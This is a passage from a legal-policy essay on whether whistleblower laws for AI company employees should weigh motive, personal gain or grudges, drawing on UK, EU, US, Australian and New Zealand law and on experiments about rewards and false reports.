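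The purpose condition still matters when the Whistleblower Directive does not apply. Suppose an employee in Berlin tells an authority about a model release that she considers reckless but that complies with the AI Act and every other law the Directive lists. If her company sues her for disclosing its secrets, she may have to rely on Article 5. She would have to show that the release was at least "wrongdoing" and that she acted to protect the public. If she had a job offer from a rival, the company could use it to dispute that purpose.

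### The British bar on personal gain

In the UK, whether a personal-gain condition applies depends on who receives the disclosure. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, workers who go to the press, or to anyone else outside the official routes, must rely on section 43G or, if the failure is exceptionally serious, section 43H. Both sections require that the worker "does not make the disclosure for purposes of personal gain". The sections on reports to employers and regulators contain no such condition.

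The Act does not define personal gain or specify how a tribunal should treat mixed purposes. It is easy to classify a worker who sells a story to a newspaper, but much harder to classify one who talks to a reporter unpaid and expects the article to impress a future employer. The words "for purposes of" at least require the tribunal to determine what she was trying to get, so a benefit that she foresaw but didn't seek should not be enough.

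A worker who speaks to the press for personal gain can lose both her claim against the employer and her protection from a confidentiality clause. Section 43J makes such a clause void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. Her disclosure is not protected, so section 43J doesn't stop the company from enforcing the clause against her.

Parliament made one exception in section 43L(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which requires a tribunal considering personal gain to disregard "any reward payable by or under any enactment". A worker may therefore hope for such a reward without breaking the condition.

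### Hypothetical: an evaluator with a job at a rival

Helen works with Ruth and Owen and knows the same facts about the unfinished safety tests. Two weeks before she discloses them, she accepts a job at a rival company that will give her shares worth £200,000. She thinks the model is dangerous, and she would also be pleased to see its release go badly.

She has four ways to use what she knows:

| Act | UK | EU | United States |
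|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting to a regulator | Probably protected, perhaps with a reduced award | Probably protected | Probably protected under SB 53; the trade-secret immunity depends on "solely" |
| Telling a journalist | Protected only without a purpose of personal gain, and if she meets the other conditions | Protected only if she meets Article 15 | Not protected by SB 53, the federal bill or the trade-secret immunity |
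| Giving documents to the rival | Almost certainly unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Trading on the information | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

Helen's report to the regulator succeeds or fails for the same reasons as Ruth's. In London, the personal-gain condition doesn't apply to this report, but a tribunal could reduce Helen's award if it found that she mainly wanted to help her new employer.

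But Helen is leaving anyway, so a lawsuit over trade secrets is a bigger threat to her than dismissal. She can reduce that risk by sending the regulator the test log and the scores without the 100 questions about viruses. The questions may be valuable to a competitor and dangerous if misused, and the regulator can ask for them later. In California she should also say which law she suspects the company of breaking, because Judge Hillman could not work out what Mr Loftus suspected. She could name the duty in SB 53 to follow a published safety framework, even though her company's promise is vague.

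Telling a journalist is riskier. In London the company would point to her shares in the rival. If bad publicity for the company raised their value by 2%, she would gain £4,000. The tribunal would have to decide whether she spoke to the journalist to get that money. The sum is small compared with the risk of a lawsuit, which suggests that she didn't. A message asking the rival for a larger share award in return for the story would be much worse for her. The rival's profit is not her own gain, even if she hopes for it.

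A whistleblower who goes to a journalist must meet the other conditions of section 43G or, in the EU, those of Article 15. The American immunity doesn't apply, because a journalist is neither an official nor an attorney and will not keep the information in confidence.

Handing documents to the rival is unprotected mainly because of who receives them, not because of the worker's motive. The EU Directive provides no route because the rival is not a regulator, and giving documents privately to one company does not make them public. In theory, a British worker can use section 43G to tell anyone, but the tribunal must consider who received the information when it decides whether the disclosure was reasonable, and a competitor can't order the company to finish its tests. Helen would lose even if she had no job offer and sincerely believed that the rival's scientists could use the files to make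 AI safer.

UK law has a narrow exception. Section 43C lets a worker report a failure to another organisation if she reasonably believes that the failure relates mainly to that organisation's conduct. If Helen discovered a serious danger in the rival's model while comparing it with her company's, she could therefore warn the rival, but this would not justify sending it documents about her company's model.

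Whistleblower law protects disclosures, and trading on the information is not a disclosure. Suppose the company's shares trade on a stock exchange at £40. Helen borrows 1,000 of them and sells them, waits until her report becomes public, then buys them back at £31 to return them, making £9,000 before costs. The trade may well be illegal insider dealing. Her report to the regulator could still be protected in Britain, because section 43B(3) excludes a disclosure only if the worker commits an offence by making it, and here the offence would be the trade. If she instead tipped off a friend so that he could trade, the tip itself could be an offence, and section 43B(3) would then exclude it.

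She might both report to the regulator and give the rival the files. The company could then dismiss her for helping the rival, and under *Kong* a British tribunal could accept that as a reason genuinely separate from the report. The tribunal should still check whether the company would have reacted in the same way without the report. In the United States, giving the rival the files would also endanger her trade-secret immunity, because it is good evidence that she did not want them only for reporting.

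### Accusations of serving a rival

AI companies already accuse departing employees of working for competitors. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers, companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits against rivals and former staff because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect AI technology.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI alleged that he copied confidential documents to a personal system the day he got access to roughly $7 million from his shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also claimed that he had admitted taking the information, verbally and in a handwritten document.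 The following month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired Li and others to obtain xAI's secrets, as Brittain reports in *Elon Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*. OpenAI denied the allegations and called the lawsuit harassment.

Neither article mentions Mr Li claiming to be a whistleblower. If xAI's allegations are true, he resembles Helen when she gives documents to the rival, and no whistleblower law would have helped him.

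In November 2026 OpenAI made a similar accusation against an Apple employee, in a lawsuit that Apple had started. According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, OpenAI alleged that the man worked at OpenAI for six months, sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts, and returned to Apple. OpenAI said that, "given the timing", he may have joined to steal the documents. Apple said that its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. Neither side's reported accusations involve whistleblowing.

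OpenAI's inference is open to doubt for the same reason as the one about Ruth's promotion, because the dates alone fit several motives. In the same filing, OpenAI complains that Apple can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of stealing trade secrets, and says that 400 people have left Apple to join OpenAI. When so many people move between competitors, a job at a rival is weak evidence that someone made a safety report to help that rival. Evidence of which files they copied and who received them is much stronger.

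Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company under California's whistleblower laws, saying it dismissed him in September 2025 for repeatedly warning about Grok's safety. He now leads an AI safety nonprofit. The article mentions no accusation that he helped a competitor, but xAI's rivals may benefit if he proves his case. A benefit to competitors is therefore a poor test of a whistleblower's purpose.

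### Paying for information

Governments that refuse to protect some disclosures made for personal gain also pay for others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, rewards people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect and do not have to show an unselfish motive.

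In October 2026 the UK government proposed a scheme to reward whistleblowers who give information to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud and corruption. The Legal 500's *Long Anticipated Whistleblower Incentive Reforms Subject To Consultation* (2026) explains that the information would have to be "significant and original" and lead to a successful outcome against a company, such as a conviction or a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, the company accepts conditions to avoid a trial. Whistleblowers would receive a percentage of the company's penalty, but only after all appeals had ended.

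Britain already has smaller reward schemes. The tax authority, HMRC, can pay a person up to 30% of the tax it collects because of their information, if that tax is at least £1.5 million. The competition authority offers up to £250,000 for information about cartels.

The government has not chosen a percentage for the SFO, but HCR Law's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) says that comparable schemes typically pay 10% to 30%. At those rates, an accountant whose evidence led to a £40 million penalty would receive £4 million to £12 million. If she thought beforehand that the SFO had a 5% chance of succeeding, her expected reward would be £200,000 to £600,000. That might offset the damage to her career, though she would have to wait years for the money.

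The argument for rewards starts from that damage. Insiders often have the only good evidence of fraud, and protection against dismissal at best restores what they lost. Reward schemes also pay only for information that leads to a result, so anyone who invents an allegation should expect nothing. British informants already have an alternative abroad. Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026) reports that more than 700 UK nationals have taken information to US authorities since 2012. Nick Ephgrave, then the SFO's director, called this a "brain drain" of intelligence, according to the law firm Ashurst. He was responding to research by Eliza Lockhart for the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, which found that rewards with suitable safeguards could make economic crime investigations more effective.

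Critics worry that paying whistleblowers could undermine their evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority considered rewards in 2014 and rejected them, and The National Law Review's *Whistleblower bounties* lists malicious reporting among its concerns. A defence lawyer could tell a jury that the accountant stands to make at least £4 million from a conviction. The accountant would also have a reason to wait while the fraud, and therefore the penalty, grew. The proposal partly addresses this incentive to delay by making promptness a factor in the size of the reward. According to Macfarlanes' *Government launches most significant review of whistleblowing framework in over 25 years* (2026), another possible factor is whether a worker used the company's internal reporting system. WilmerHale's *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package* (2024) accepts rewards in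 principle but predicts that they will achieve little without stronger protection from retaliation.

The argument for keeping a bar on private gain is that buyers want different things. A newspaper pays for a good story, and a rival pays for useful secrets, which may have nothing to do with wrongdoing. The SFO would pay for evidence that helps it punish a company. It could refuse to pay anyone who took part in the crime or obtained the information dishonestly, and the government is considering a new offence of knowingly making a false report. A legislature can therefore consistently encourage a financial motive in an official scheme while distrusting it elsewhere. The exception for statutory rewards in section 43L(2) already makes this distinction.

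The law is less clear for a British worker who reports to the SEC in the hope of a reward. The SEC is not on the UK's official list of regulators, so she would probably have to rely on section 43G or 43H, where the personal-gain condition applies. Whether she met that condition could depend on whether "any enactment" includes an American statute. If a tribunal decided that the phrase covers only British legislation, she could receive millions of dollars from the SEC and still have no protection in Britain against dismissal for the report.

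The bad-faith reduction could cause another conflict. Section 43L(2) tells tribunals to disregard statutory rewards when they decide whether a worker acted for personal gain, but not when they decide whether she acted in good faith. Suppose the accountant goes to the SFO mainly for the money, her employer dismisses her, and a tribunal assesses her compensation at £200,000. On the *Street* reading of good faith, the tribunal could deduct up to £50,000 for a motive that the government had encouraged. It could also decide that a reduction would be unjust and deduct nothing, which would be the sensible decision.

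Most AI safety reports would not earn a reward under either scheme, because both concern financial wrongdoing. Helen might qualify if her company had told investors that it finished every test before release, since she could then have evidence that it misled them. If it had told investors nothing about the tests, her report might prevent far more harm than a report of fraud would, but neither the SEC nor the SFO would have a penalty to pay her from.

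## Checking whether motive predicts accuracy and whether tests deter reports

Legislators who distrust Ruth's anger or Helen's job offer usually assume that people with such motives make worse reports. Those who want the law to ignore motive assume that a test of it scares off people who have something true to say. Both sides are making claims about behaviour that research could in principle check:

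1. Are reports made from bad motives less accurate than others?
2. Do motive tests discourage true reports?
3. Do weaker tests bring in more false reports?

Even if bad motives do make reports less accurate, a motive test may be a poor remedy. A regulator might, for example, receive 100 reports from people with a grudge, of which 60 are true, and 100 from people without one, of which 80 are true. A law that refused protection to everyone with a grudge would exclude 40 false reports and 60 true ones. The requirement of reasonable belief should already exclude many of the false ones. Motive is useful to a tribunal only if it reveals something about accuracy that the worker's evidence doesn't.

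Whether a test deters people depends partly on whether they know about it. Grant Thornton's study for the UK government reports that some workers don't know what the protections are or how to qualify for them. A good-faith rule can't deter these workers unless a lawyer or union official tells them about it first.

### Heyes and Kapur's model

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, model a regulator that receives tip-offs from employees and must decide how readily to follow them up and how severely to punish the wrongdoers it catches. Psychologists disagree about why people blow the whistle, so Heyes and Kapur turn the competing theories into alternative rules for how employees behave. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, describe the motives in the model as clearing one's conscience, concern for social welfare, and disgruntlement.

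An employee's motive for reporting could matter to the regulator. An employee who reports to clear her conscience may feel better as soon as she has sent the report, whatever happens next. One who cares about welfare has little reason to take the risk if the regulator ignores most tip-offs. A disgruntled employee may want her employer to suffer, so a larger fine may make reporting more attractive to her, even if her evidence is weak.

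Heyes and Kapur conclude that the best policy depends on which motive one attributes to whistleblowers. In general, though, the regulator should not impose the maximum penalty or routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

This gives little support to a legal test of motive. The regulator in the model chooses a policy according to why employees in general report, which is very different from a tribunal deciding why Ruth did. Its choices also concern investigating and punishing wrongdoers, not protecting whistleblowers. And the model assumes motives instead of measuring them, so a legislator can't learn from it how many whistleblowers act from spite.

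Other models treat false reports more directly. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015), an employee suffers personally for reporting, but she can also report a violation that never happened, with some chance of success. The reward tempts her to lie, so she needs no ill will towards her employer to do so.

### An experiment on protection and false reports

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested the effects of legal protection in a game with 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. Each person played one of six versions of the game for 30 rounds. In every round, the computer formed new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor, and a bystander who made no decisions.

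The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, but the bystander would then lose at least as many. The employee decided whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate, and could ask even if the employer had done nothing wrong. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had made a report. An investigation always revealed whether the employer had broken the rule, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points.

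In the main versions, about half the employees were less productive than the person who would replace them. Without legal protection, employers dismissed almost all of these employees, whether or not they had reported anything. A law that protected anyone who reported therefore gave them a strong selfish reason to do so. These employees correspond to the workers who German scholars fear will play the "whistleblower card".

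The table gives the results of four versions, which differ in what an employee had to do to be safe from dismissal.

| | No protection | Any report protects | Report must lead to an investigation | Investigation must find wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees: real wrongdoing reported | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| Less productive employees: false report when there was none | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
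| More productive employees: real wrongdoing reported | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| More productive employees: false report when there was none | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Share of all reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protecting every report brought in many more true reports, but false ones increased too, most of all among employees who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

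When any report brought protection, employers broke the rule in 39% of rounds with a less productive employee and 56% of rounds with a more productive one. The published rates imply that roughly 43% of less productive employees' reports were true, compared with roughly 75% of more productive employees' reports. About half of this gap arises because employers broke the rule less often with less productive employees. The rest is probably due to the selfish motive, so a bad motive did predict inaccuracy in this game.

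A motive test would still have been a clumsy solution. At the same rates, 100 rounds with less productive employees would produce about 38 true reports and 49 false ones. A law that excluded everyone with a job to save would have left all 87 reports unprotected, including the true ones. When protection instead depended on the investigation finding wrongdoing, with no question about motives, the less productive employees made far fewer false reports and still reported 92% of real wrongdoing.

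Legislators should not simply copy that version. Mechtenberg and colleagues say they don't recommend it as a policy, partly because real whistleblowers may wait a long time for a court to establish the wrongdoing. The version would also leave honest mistakes unprotected. The nurse who misread the drug charts would lose her job for a reasonable error, and other nurses might then wait until they were certain before reporting.

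Prosecutors also investigated fewer reports when employees were protected. They investigated 93% of reports when there was no protection, but only 65% when employees were protected for any report. The share of wrongdoing that went undetected rose from 29% to 38%, even though employees reported more of it. Protection did not significantly reduce how often employers broke the rule.

False reports explain only part of the prosecutors' reluctance. Given the points they could win or lose, investigating was worthwhile only if a report had at least a two-thirds chance of being true. When any report brought protection, only 58% of reports were true, so prosecutors had good reason to be selective. But when protection required proof of wrongdoing, 76% were true, and prosecutors still ignored about a fifth of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative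 reports are once whistleblowers have protection. An earlier version of their paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), put more of the blame on fraudulent claims.

In the last two versions, replacement workers were no more productive than the less productive employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. Protection increased true reports even more in these versions, from about half of all wrongdoing to more than 90%. False reports rose from 5–6% to 48% among more productive employees and 61% among less productive ones.

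The game probably exaggerates the problem of false reports. Employees chose separately what to do if the employer had broken the rule and if it had not, so anyone who made a false report knew it was false. Real whistleblower laws don't protect knowingly false reports, but the game had no way to detect or penalize them. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer unfounded claims in real workplaces, where making one can damage a person's career. Participants also had little chance to develop a grudge, because they met different people in each round.

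None of the experiment's six versions included a motive test, but they give a rough upper limit on how many true reports such a test could deter by threatening people's protection. A motive test removes protection from some workers, so it should deter fewer true reports than removing protection from everyone. Removing it from everyone reduced the reporting of real wrongdoing by 21 to 25 percentage points in the main versions and by 40 to 47 points in the last two. The limit doesn't cover workers who may stay silent because they don't want strangers to question their character.

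### An experiment on rewards and public judgement

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied how money and the fear of other people's judgement affect reporting, using 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six people represented the public and the others formed firms of three, each with a manager and two employees. The members of each firm first solved puzzles together for shared earnings, to create some loyalty.

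The manager could break the law, which would double a fund that the firm shared but cost each member of the public $1. The employees therefore stood to gain too. Each employee said in advance whether they would report the manager for breaking the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

Butler and colleagues varied three conditions, making eight combinations. Some employees could earn a $5 reward for reporting, which turned their loss into a gain of $2.50. In some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face. In some sessions, the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money.

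The percentages of employees who were willing to report were as follows:

| | Public unaware of its losses | Public aware of its losses |
|---|---|---|
| No reward, no messages | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no messages | 59% | 21% |
| No reward, messages | 9% | 18% |
| Reward, messages | 40% | 57% |

Rewards at least tripled the share in three of the four comparisons. They made almost no difference in the fourth, where the public knew about its losses but couldn't send messages. Butler and colleagues say they can only speculate about why. One possibility is that the money displaced a moral wish to help the victims.

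The prospect of public judgement reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public was unaware of its losses. When the public knew, judgement increased reporting, but only if there was a reward. Employees seem to have expected people to see them as snitches if the harm was hidden, but they were mostly wrong. In the sessions with hidden harm and no reward, 72% of the public sent a smiling face and 11% a frowning one. Nobody sent a frowning face to a whistleblower who could collect a reward.

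This matters for motive tests because an employee who knows that a tribunal may examine her character might also expect a harsher judgement than she would get. But seeing a frowning face on a screen is very different from facing a day of cross-examination, so the experiment can't show how large the effect of a motive test would be.

The experiment was also small. Only 206 participants were employees, and the 9% in the table is two people out of 22. More importantly, employees could report a manager only if the manager had broken the law. The experiment therefore shows that a financial motive can produce more true reports, but it did not test whether the motive would also produce false ones.

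Payment doesn't always help. For *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin ran a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan education ministry reported confidentially on whether colleagues came to work. Some could earn money for reporting an absence, and some saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Fiorin concludes that rewards can backfire, because people may morally object to being paid for harming others. In Santa Barbara the target was a manager who had harmed the public, so employees may have felt less guilty about taking money to report that.

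A personal stake of another kind seems to encourage reporting. In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that insiders harmed by misconduct were more likely to report it than those who were unaffected or had profited from it. If this also holds at work, the people most willing to report will often have a reason to resent the wrongdoer, and a law that treated their resentment as bad faith would discourage some of them from reporting.

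### Why people report at work

Outside a laboratory, researchers rarely know how much wrongdoing went unreported or how many reports were false. They mostly study frauds that came to light or ask whistleblowers why they reported.

Butler and colleagues cite research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales on 216 securities lawsuits against large US corporations. The researchers compared industries according to whether employees could seek rewards under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of what they recover. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds where the Act could apply and 14% where it could not. This fits the finding from Santa Barbara that money brings in true reports. The data exclude reports that uncovered no fraud, so they don't show how many worthless reports the rewards attracted.

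Whistleblowers who could receive a reward may have reported for other reasons. According to Starling Insights' *Whistleblowers speaking up or speaking out*, Aiyesha Dey and Jonas Heese of Harvard Business School studied about 2,400 people who had sued under the False Claims Act and found that financial gain was not typically their motive. But people who might receive millions of dollars have good reason to give researchers, and themselves, another explanation.

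The existing evidence that moral concerns are whistleblowers' main motive is mixed, according to *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019). *The motivations of external whistleblowers* (Park and Lewis, 2019) distinguishes morality from emotion and from a weighing of costs and benefits. This distinction is useful in the dispute about disgruntled workers, because anger can be a response to the wrongdoing itself. A safety tester who is furious that her company hid a test result is disgruntled, but she may also be acting from conscience.

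Employers and officials tend to be more suspicious. Mechtenberg and colleagues quote a study of New York City's administration, which said that some disgruntled or poorly performing employees file whistleblower claims to keep their jobs or harass their supervisors. They also quote a practitioner who told *USA Today* in 2004 that some whistleblowers raise issues to gain protection for marginal performance. The practitioner was complaining about motive, though, and conceded that the issues had some merit.

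Statistics about failed complaints are also easy to misread. The US Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration decided 27,921 whistleblower cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56% of them. These cases were complaints of retaliation, which a worker can lose because the employer had another reason for firing her, so the figure does not mean that 56% of the original reports were false. Similarly, the Australian figure for personal grievances that Özen cites describes what the reports were about, not whether they were true.

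### Counting UK tribunal claims

The UK seems to offer a natural test because it abolished its good-faith condition on 25 June 2013. A researcher could count the claims that failed on good faith before that date and those that have failed on the public-interest test since.

Grant Thornton attempted a broader analysis for the government, using a generative AI model to extract the main facts from tribunal judgments and related documents dated between February 2017 and March 2023. It left the results out of the study because they were too inaccurate for meaningful analysis. Even accurate results would have shown little about the old rule, because few of the documents concerned disclosures made before June 2013.

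Judgments are also an unreliable sample of disputes. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2020) writes that most whistleblowing cases settle before a full hearing. Under the old rule, an employer with angry emails from the worker could have used them to settle cheaply, and the good-faith test would have affected the outcome without appearing in any judgment. A count of judgments would miss such cases, as well as workers who never reported anything because they feared the test.

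Even a complete count of claims that failed on good faith would not measure accuracy. Mrs Street's claim failed although she believed her allegations, and Ms Lucas's failed at first although the tribunal accepted her allegations as true. Anyone who counted these as inaccurate reports would be assuming that motive predicts accuracy, which the count was supposed to test.

Any change after 2013 would be hard to attribute to the abolition of the good-faith condition, because the public-interest test took effect on the same day and the government charged fees for tribunal claims from the following month until 2017. The number of reports reaching regulators might be a better measure than the number of claims. Grant Thornton found an upward trend in those reports, but its figures start only in the year to March 2018, and it warns that they are incomplete and inconsistent.

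### How far the evidence applies to AI employees

None of these studies examined AI employees as a group, and the students in Hamburg and Santa Barbara faced much simpler decisions. They knew what counted as breaking the rule. In Hamburg an investigation also established the truth every time, which no investigation can do for a forecast. If an employee says there is a 10% chance of a disaster and none happens, she may still have been right. To compare the accuracy of AI whistleblowers, researchers would have to assess their factual claims separately from their forecasts, and would need many forecasts.

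The incentives differ too. Mechtenberg and colleagues think job protection is most likely to be the main motive for people with few other job opportunities. An AI engineer with offers from three rivals has much less reason to invent a safety problem to keep her job. But one whose shares vest in two months might have more reason than an ordinary employee, because a short delay in her dismissal could be worth a lot of money. Neither possibility justifies assuming that AI employees report more or less honestly than others.

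The experiments are least helpful about people like Owen, whose convictions might lead them to misread evidence. The false reports in Hamburg were lies by people who stood to gain from them, and the Santa Barbara experiment allowed no false reports. Neither included participants who sincerely believed something untrue because it fitted what they already thought. Critics of AI whistleblowers often have that kind of error in mind, and penalties for knowingly false reports would not prevent it.

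Regulators such as the EU's AI Office could collect better evidence by recording, for each report they receive about AI, which factual claims they confirmed and whether the employer had alleged a grudge, a campaign or a link to a competitor. If reports that drew such allegations proved about as accurate as the rest, employers would find it harder to argue that motive predicts accuracy. If they proved much less accurate, regulators would still have to find out whether the whistleblowers' evidence had already shown that the reports were weak.

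## Choosing and drafting a motive rule for AI whistleblower laws

Nobody has measured how often AI employees with a grudge turn out to be right, so a legislature must choose a motive rule mostly by argument. Supporters of a motive test worry about employers, about the people accused in reports, and about the purpose of whistleblower law, while opponents worry about losing information that the public needs.

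### Arguments for a motive test

An AI company lets its evaluators see unreleased models, failed tests and security weaknesses because it trusts them to use that knowledge for its work. A whistleblower law frees them from part of their duty of loyalty to protect the public. On this view, an evaluator who uses that freedom to hurt her manager abuses it, and the company should be able to treat her like anyone else who betrays a confidence.

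The law frees a whistleblower to speak because the public needs the information, and her anger doesn't reduce that need. Loyalty to her employer is a better reason to limit whom she tells and how much she reveals than to test her motive, and a statute can set those limits without examining her feelings. Most whistleblowers go to their employer first anyway. Blueprint for Free Speech, which scores national laws against the EU Directive, puts the share at more than 90%.

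Fairness to the accused is a more serious concern. A manager may spend months under investigation, and colleagues may remember the accusation longer than the result. An enemy can cause this harm without lying. Suppose Ruth reports that her manager approved the release with two tests unfinished, but leaves out that he had twice asked for a delay. Everything she writes is true, and she reasonably believes that the release was dangerous. Neither a reasonable-belief test nor a penalty for knowing falsehood would stop her.

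A motive test would come too late to help the manager, though. It would apply when Ruth sued the company for dismissing her, and the manager might not be a party to the case. If she lost, he would get nothing from the money the company saved. He needs a fair investigator who keeps the accusation confidential, hears his side and looks for the emails in which he asked for a delay.

A motive test might also deter malicious reports, because people who want to use the law to harm someone may hold back if they could lose their jobs without compensation. But the same risk may deter people with mixed motives who have something true to report, and people set on revenge may be the hardest to deter. In the Hamburg experiment, a condition about proof greatly reduced false reports without any test of motive.

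Finally, a motive test might reserve protection for public concerns, because a worker in a private dispute usually wants something for herself. Courts and regulators have limited time, and legislators may lose patience with a whistleblower law that workers use mainly for disputes about bonuses. But the *Street* test was poor at excluding private disputes, and a rule based on who the problem affects separates public from private concerns better.

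### Arguments against a motive test

If a model can help an amateur make a virus, the danger is the same whether the employee who reports it loves the company or hates it. A law that doesn't protect employees who hate their company will lose some true warnings. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a best-practice guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), Ganz and Koch (2026) write that AI employees can detect risks much better than an outside regulator can. They cite research that attributes the discovery of 40% of fraud in other industries to whistleblowing and 16.5% to internal audits. These figures are evidence that insiders matter, but Ganz and Koch do not break them down by motive.

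Defenders of a motive test can reply that the source matters when nobody can check the information. A regulator can read a test log, but to predict what the model might do next year it has to rely partly on the evaluator's judgement, which a grudge may distort. That risk justifies getting a second opinion, but it is a poor reason to let the company dismiss the evaluator for reporting, because a court can examine the grounds for her forecast directly.

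Another objection is that motives are usually mixed. Ruth may be angry about her promotion, worried about viruses and tired of her job, and she may not know which of these made her write to the regulator. The best reply is that in every whistleblowing case over a dismissal, the court already has to decide why the employer dismissed the worker, so it could presumably decide why the worker spoke. But the court has to examine the employer's reason because the law forbids dismissing someone for a protected disclosure. The legislature can choose whether to make the court examine the worker's reason as well.

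A motive test also makes the trial about the worker's character. The company's lawyers ask for her private messages, former colleagues describe her as difficult, and the court spends less time on the AI model. A motive-neutral rule does not completely prevent this, since a company can still use a grudge as evidence that she lied, but it lets the judge end the inquiry sooner. If the company admits that Ruth believed her figures and had adequate grounds for them, the judge has no reason to hear more about her promotion.

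Opponents of motive tests also argue that workers can't predict how a court will rank their motives years later. A worker can't be sure a court will find her belief reasonable either, but she can reduce that uncertainty before she reports by rereading the log, asking a colleague to check the chart and writing down what she saw. She can do little to change a motive such as dislike of her manager.

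The arguments against denying protection because of a whistleblower's motive are stronger, mainly because other rules address malice and private disputes more directly. But concerns about both are legitimate, and a legislature that only deletes "good faith" from a statute has not addressed them.

### Comparing the options

The table compares the main options by how they treat a true, well-founded report that an employee makes mainly from spite.

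| Option | Result for the spiteful employee | What the rule filters out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith as a bar, including freedom from ulterior motive | No protection | Reports made mainly for another purpose | Loses true reports and is hard to predict |
| Public-interest test | Protection if she also reasonably believed that the report served the public | Disclosures by people who thought only of themselves | Courts can confuse belief with motive |
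| Motive-neutral rule with reasonable belief | Protection | Inventions and careless guesses | Lets in private disputes if the list of wrongdoing is broad |
| Reduction of compensation | Protection, but perhaps a smaller award | Nothing | Both sides still have to argue about motive |
| Exclusion of personal grievances | Protection | Complaints that affect only the worker | Courts may look at the quarrel instead of the content |
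| Penalties for knowing falsehood | Protection, with no penalty | Lies | A vague penalty may frighten honest people |

A legislature can combine several of these. It could easily adopt a motive-neutral rule and also exclude personal grievances and penalize knowing falsehood, but it can't combine a motive-neutral rule with a bar.

A separate public-interest test would add little to a law that covers only dangers to the public. An evaluator who reasonably believes that a model endangers thousands of people will almost always believe that reporting it is in the public interest. The test would mainly give her employer another of her beliefs to dispute. The test is more useful in a general law like the UK's, which covers a breach of any legal obligation.

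Excluding personal grievances is useful for the same reason, and the federal AI bill may need such an exclusion because the U.S. Senate text defines an AI violation to include any breach of federal law "committed during" the development of AI. Suppose a worker who labels training data complains that the company owes her $300 in overtime. She could argue that it broke federal wage law while developing AI, and if it dismissed her for complaining, she could claim double back pay under a law meant for AI risks. Federal wage law already forbids employers to retaliate against workers for such complaints, so she would still have a remedy if the AI bill excluded them.

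Reducing compensation is mainly a political compromise, as it was in the UK. It is much less harsh than barring the claim, but motive can still be disputed in the case, and the reduction does not stop any false report that would pass the belief test. A penalty for false reports is easier to justify, provided that it applies only to people who knew the information was untrue. The United States may not need a new offence for reports to federal agencies, because knowingly making a false statement to one on a matter of any importance is already a crime.

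### Australia's 2019 reform

Australia replaced its good-faith condition with a rule that disregards motive but excludes personal grievances. The Treasury Laws Amendment (Enhancing Whistleblower Protections) Act 2019 made this change to the Corporations Act 2001, with effect from 1 July 2019. A whistleblower now needs reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct, or an improper state of affairs, in a company. Suspicion is a lower standard than belief, so an evaluator who has seen signs that a test was concealed need not be convinced that it was.

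The list of subjects includes conduct that endangers the public, even if it breaks no particular law. An AI employee could therefore report a reckless release without first finding a rule against it.

Section 1317AADA excludes a "personal work-related grievance", which is a complaint about the whistleblower's present or former job that has implications for them personally but no other significant implications for the company. The statute's examples include a conflict with a colleague and a decision about a promotion. The exclusion does not apply to information about a danger to the public or the more serious offences, or to a complaint about being punished for whistleblowing.

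The exclusion also applies only "to the extent that" the information concerns such a grievance. If Ruth complained about her promotion and the unfinished virus test in one email, only the part about the test would be protected. A court would divide the email by its content, without having to decide which subject mattered more to her.

The section suits AI less well where it measures significance by the effect on a company, because an unsafe model may do most of its harm to other people. Australia avoids this problem because the exclusion never covers a danger to the public. A legislature that copied the definition without that exception could exclude a report of a problem that mattered a great deal to users but barely affected the company.

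### New Zealand's 2022 Act

New Zealand kept a reference to bad faith in its Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022, which took effect on 1 July 2022. To be protected, a person must believe on reasonable grounds that there is or has been serious wrongdoing in or by their organisation, follow the Act's rules on disclosure, and not disclose the information in bad faith. A person who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected.

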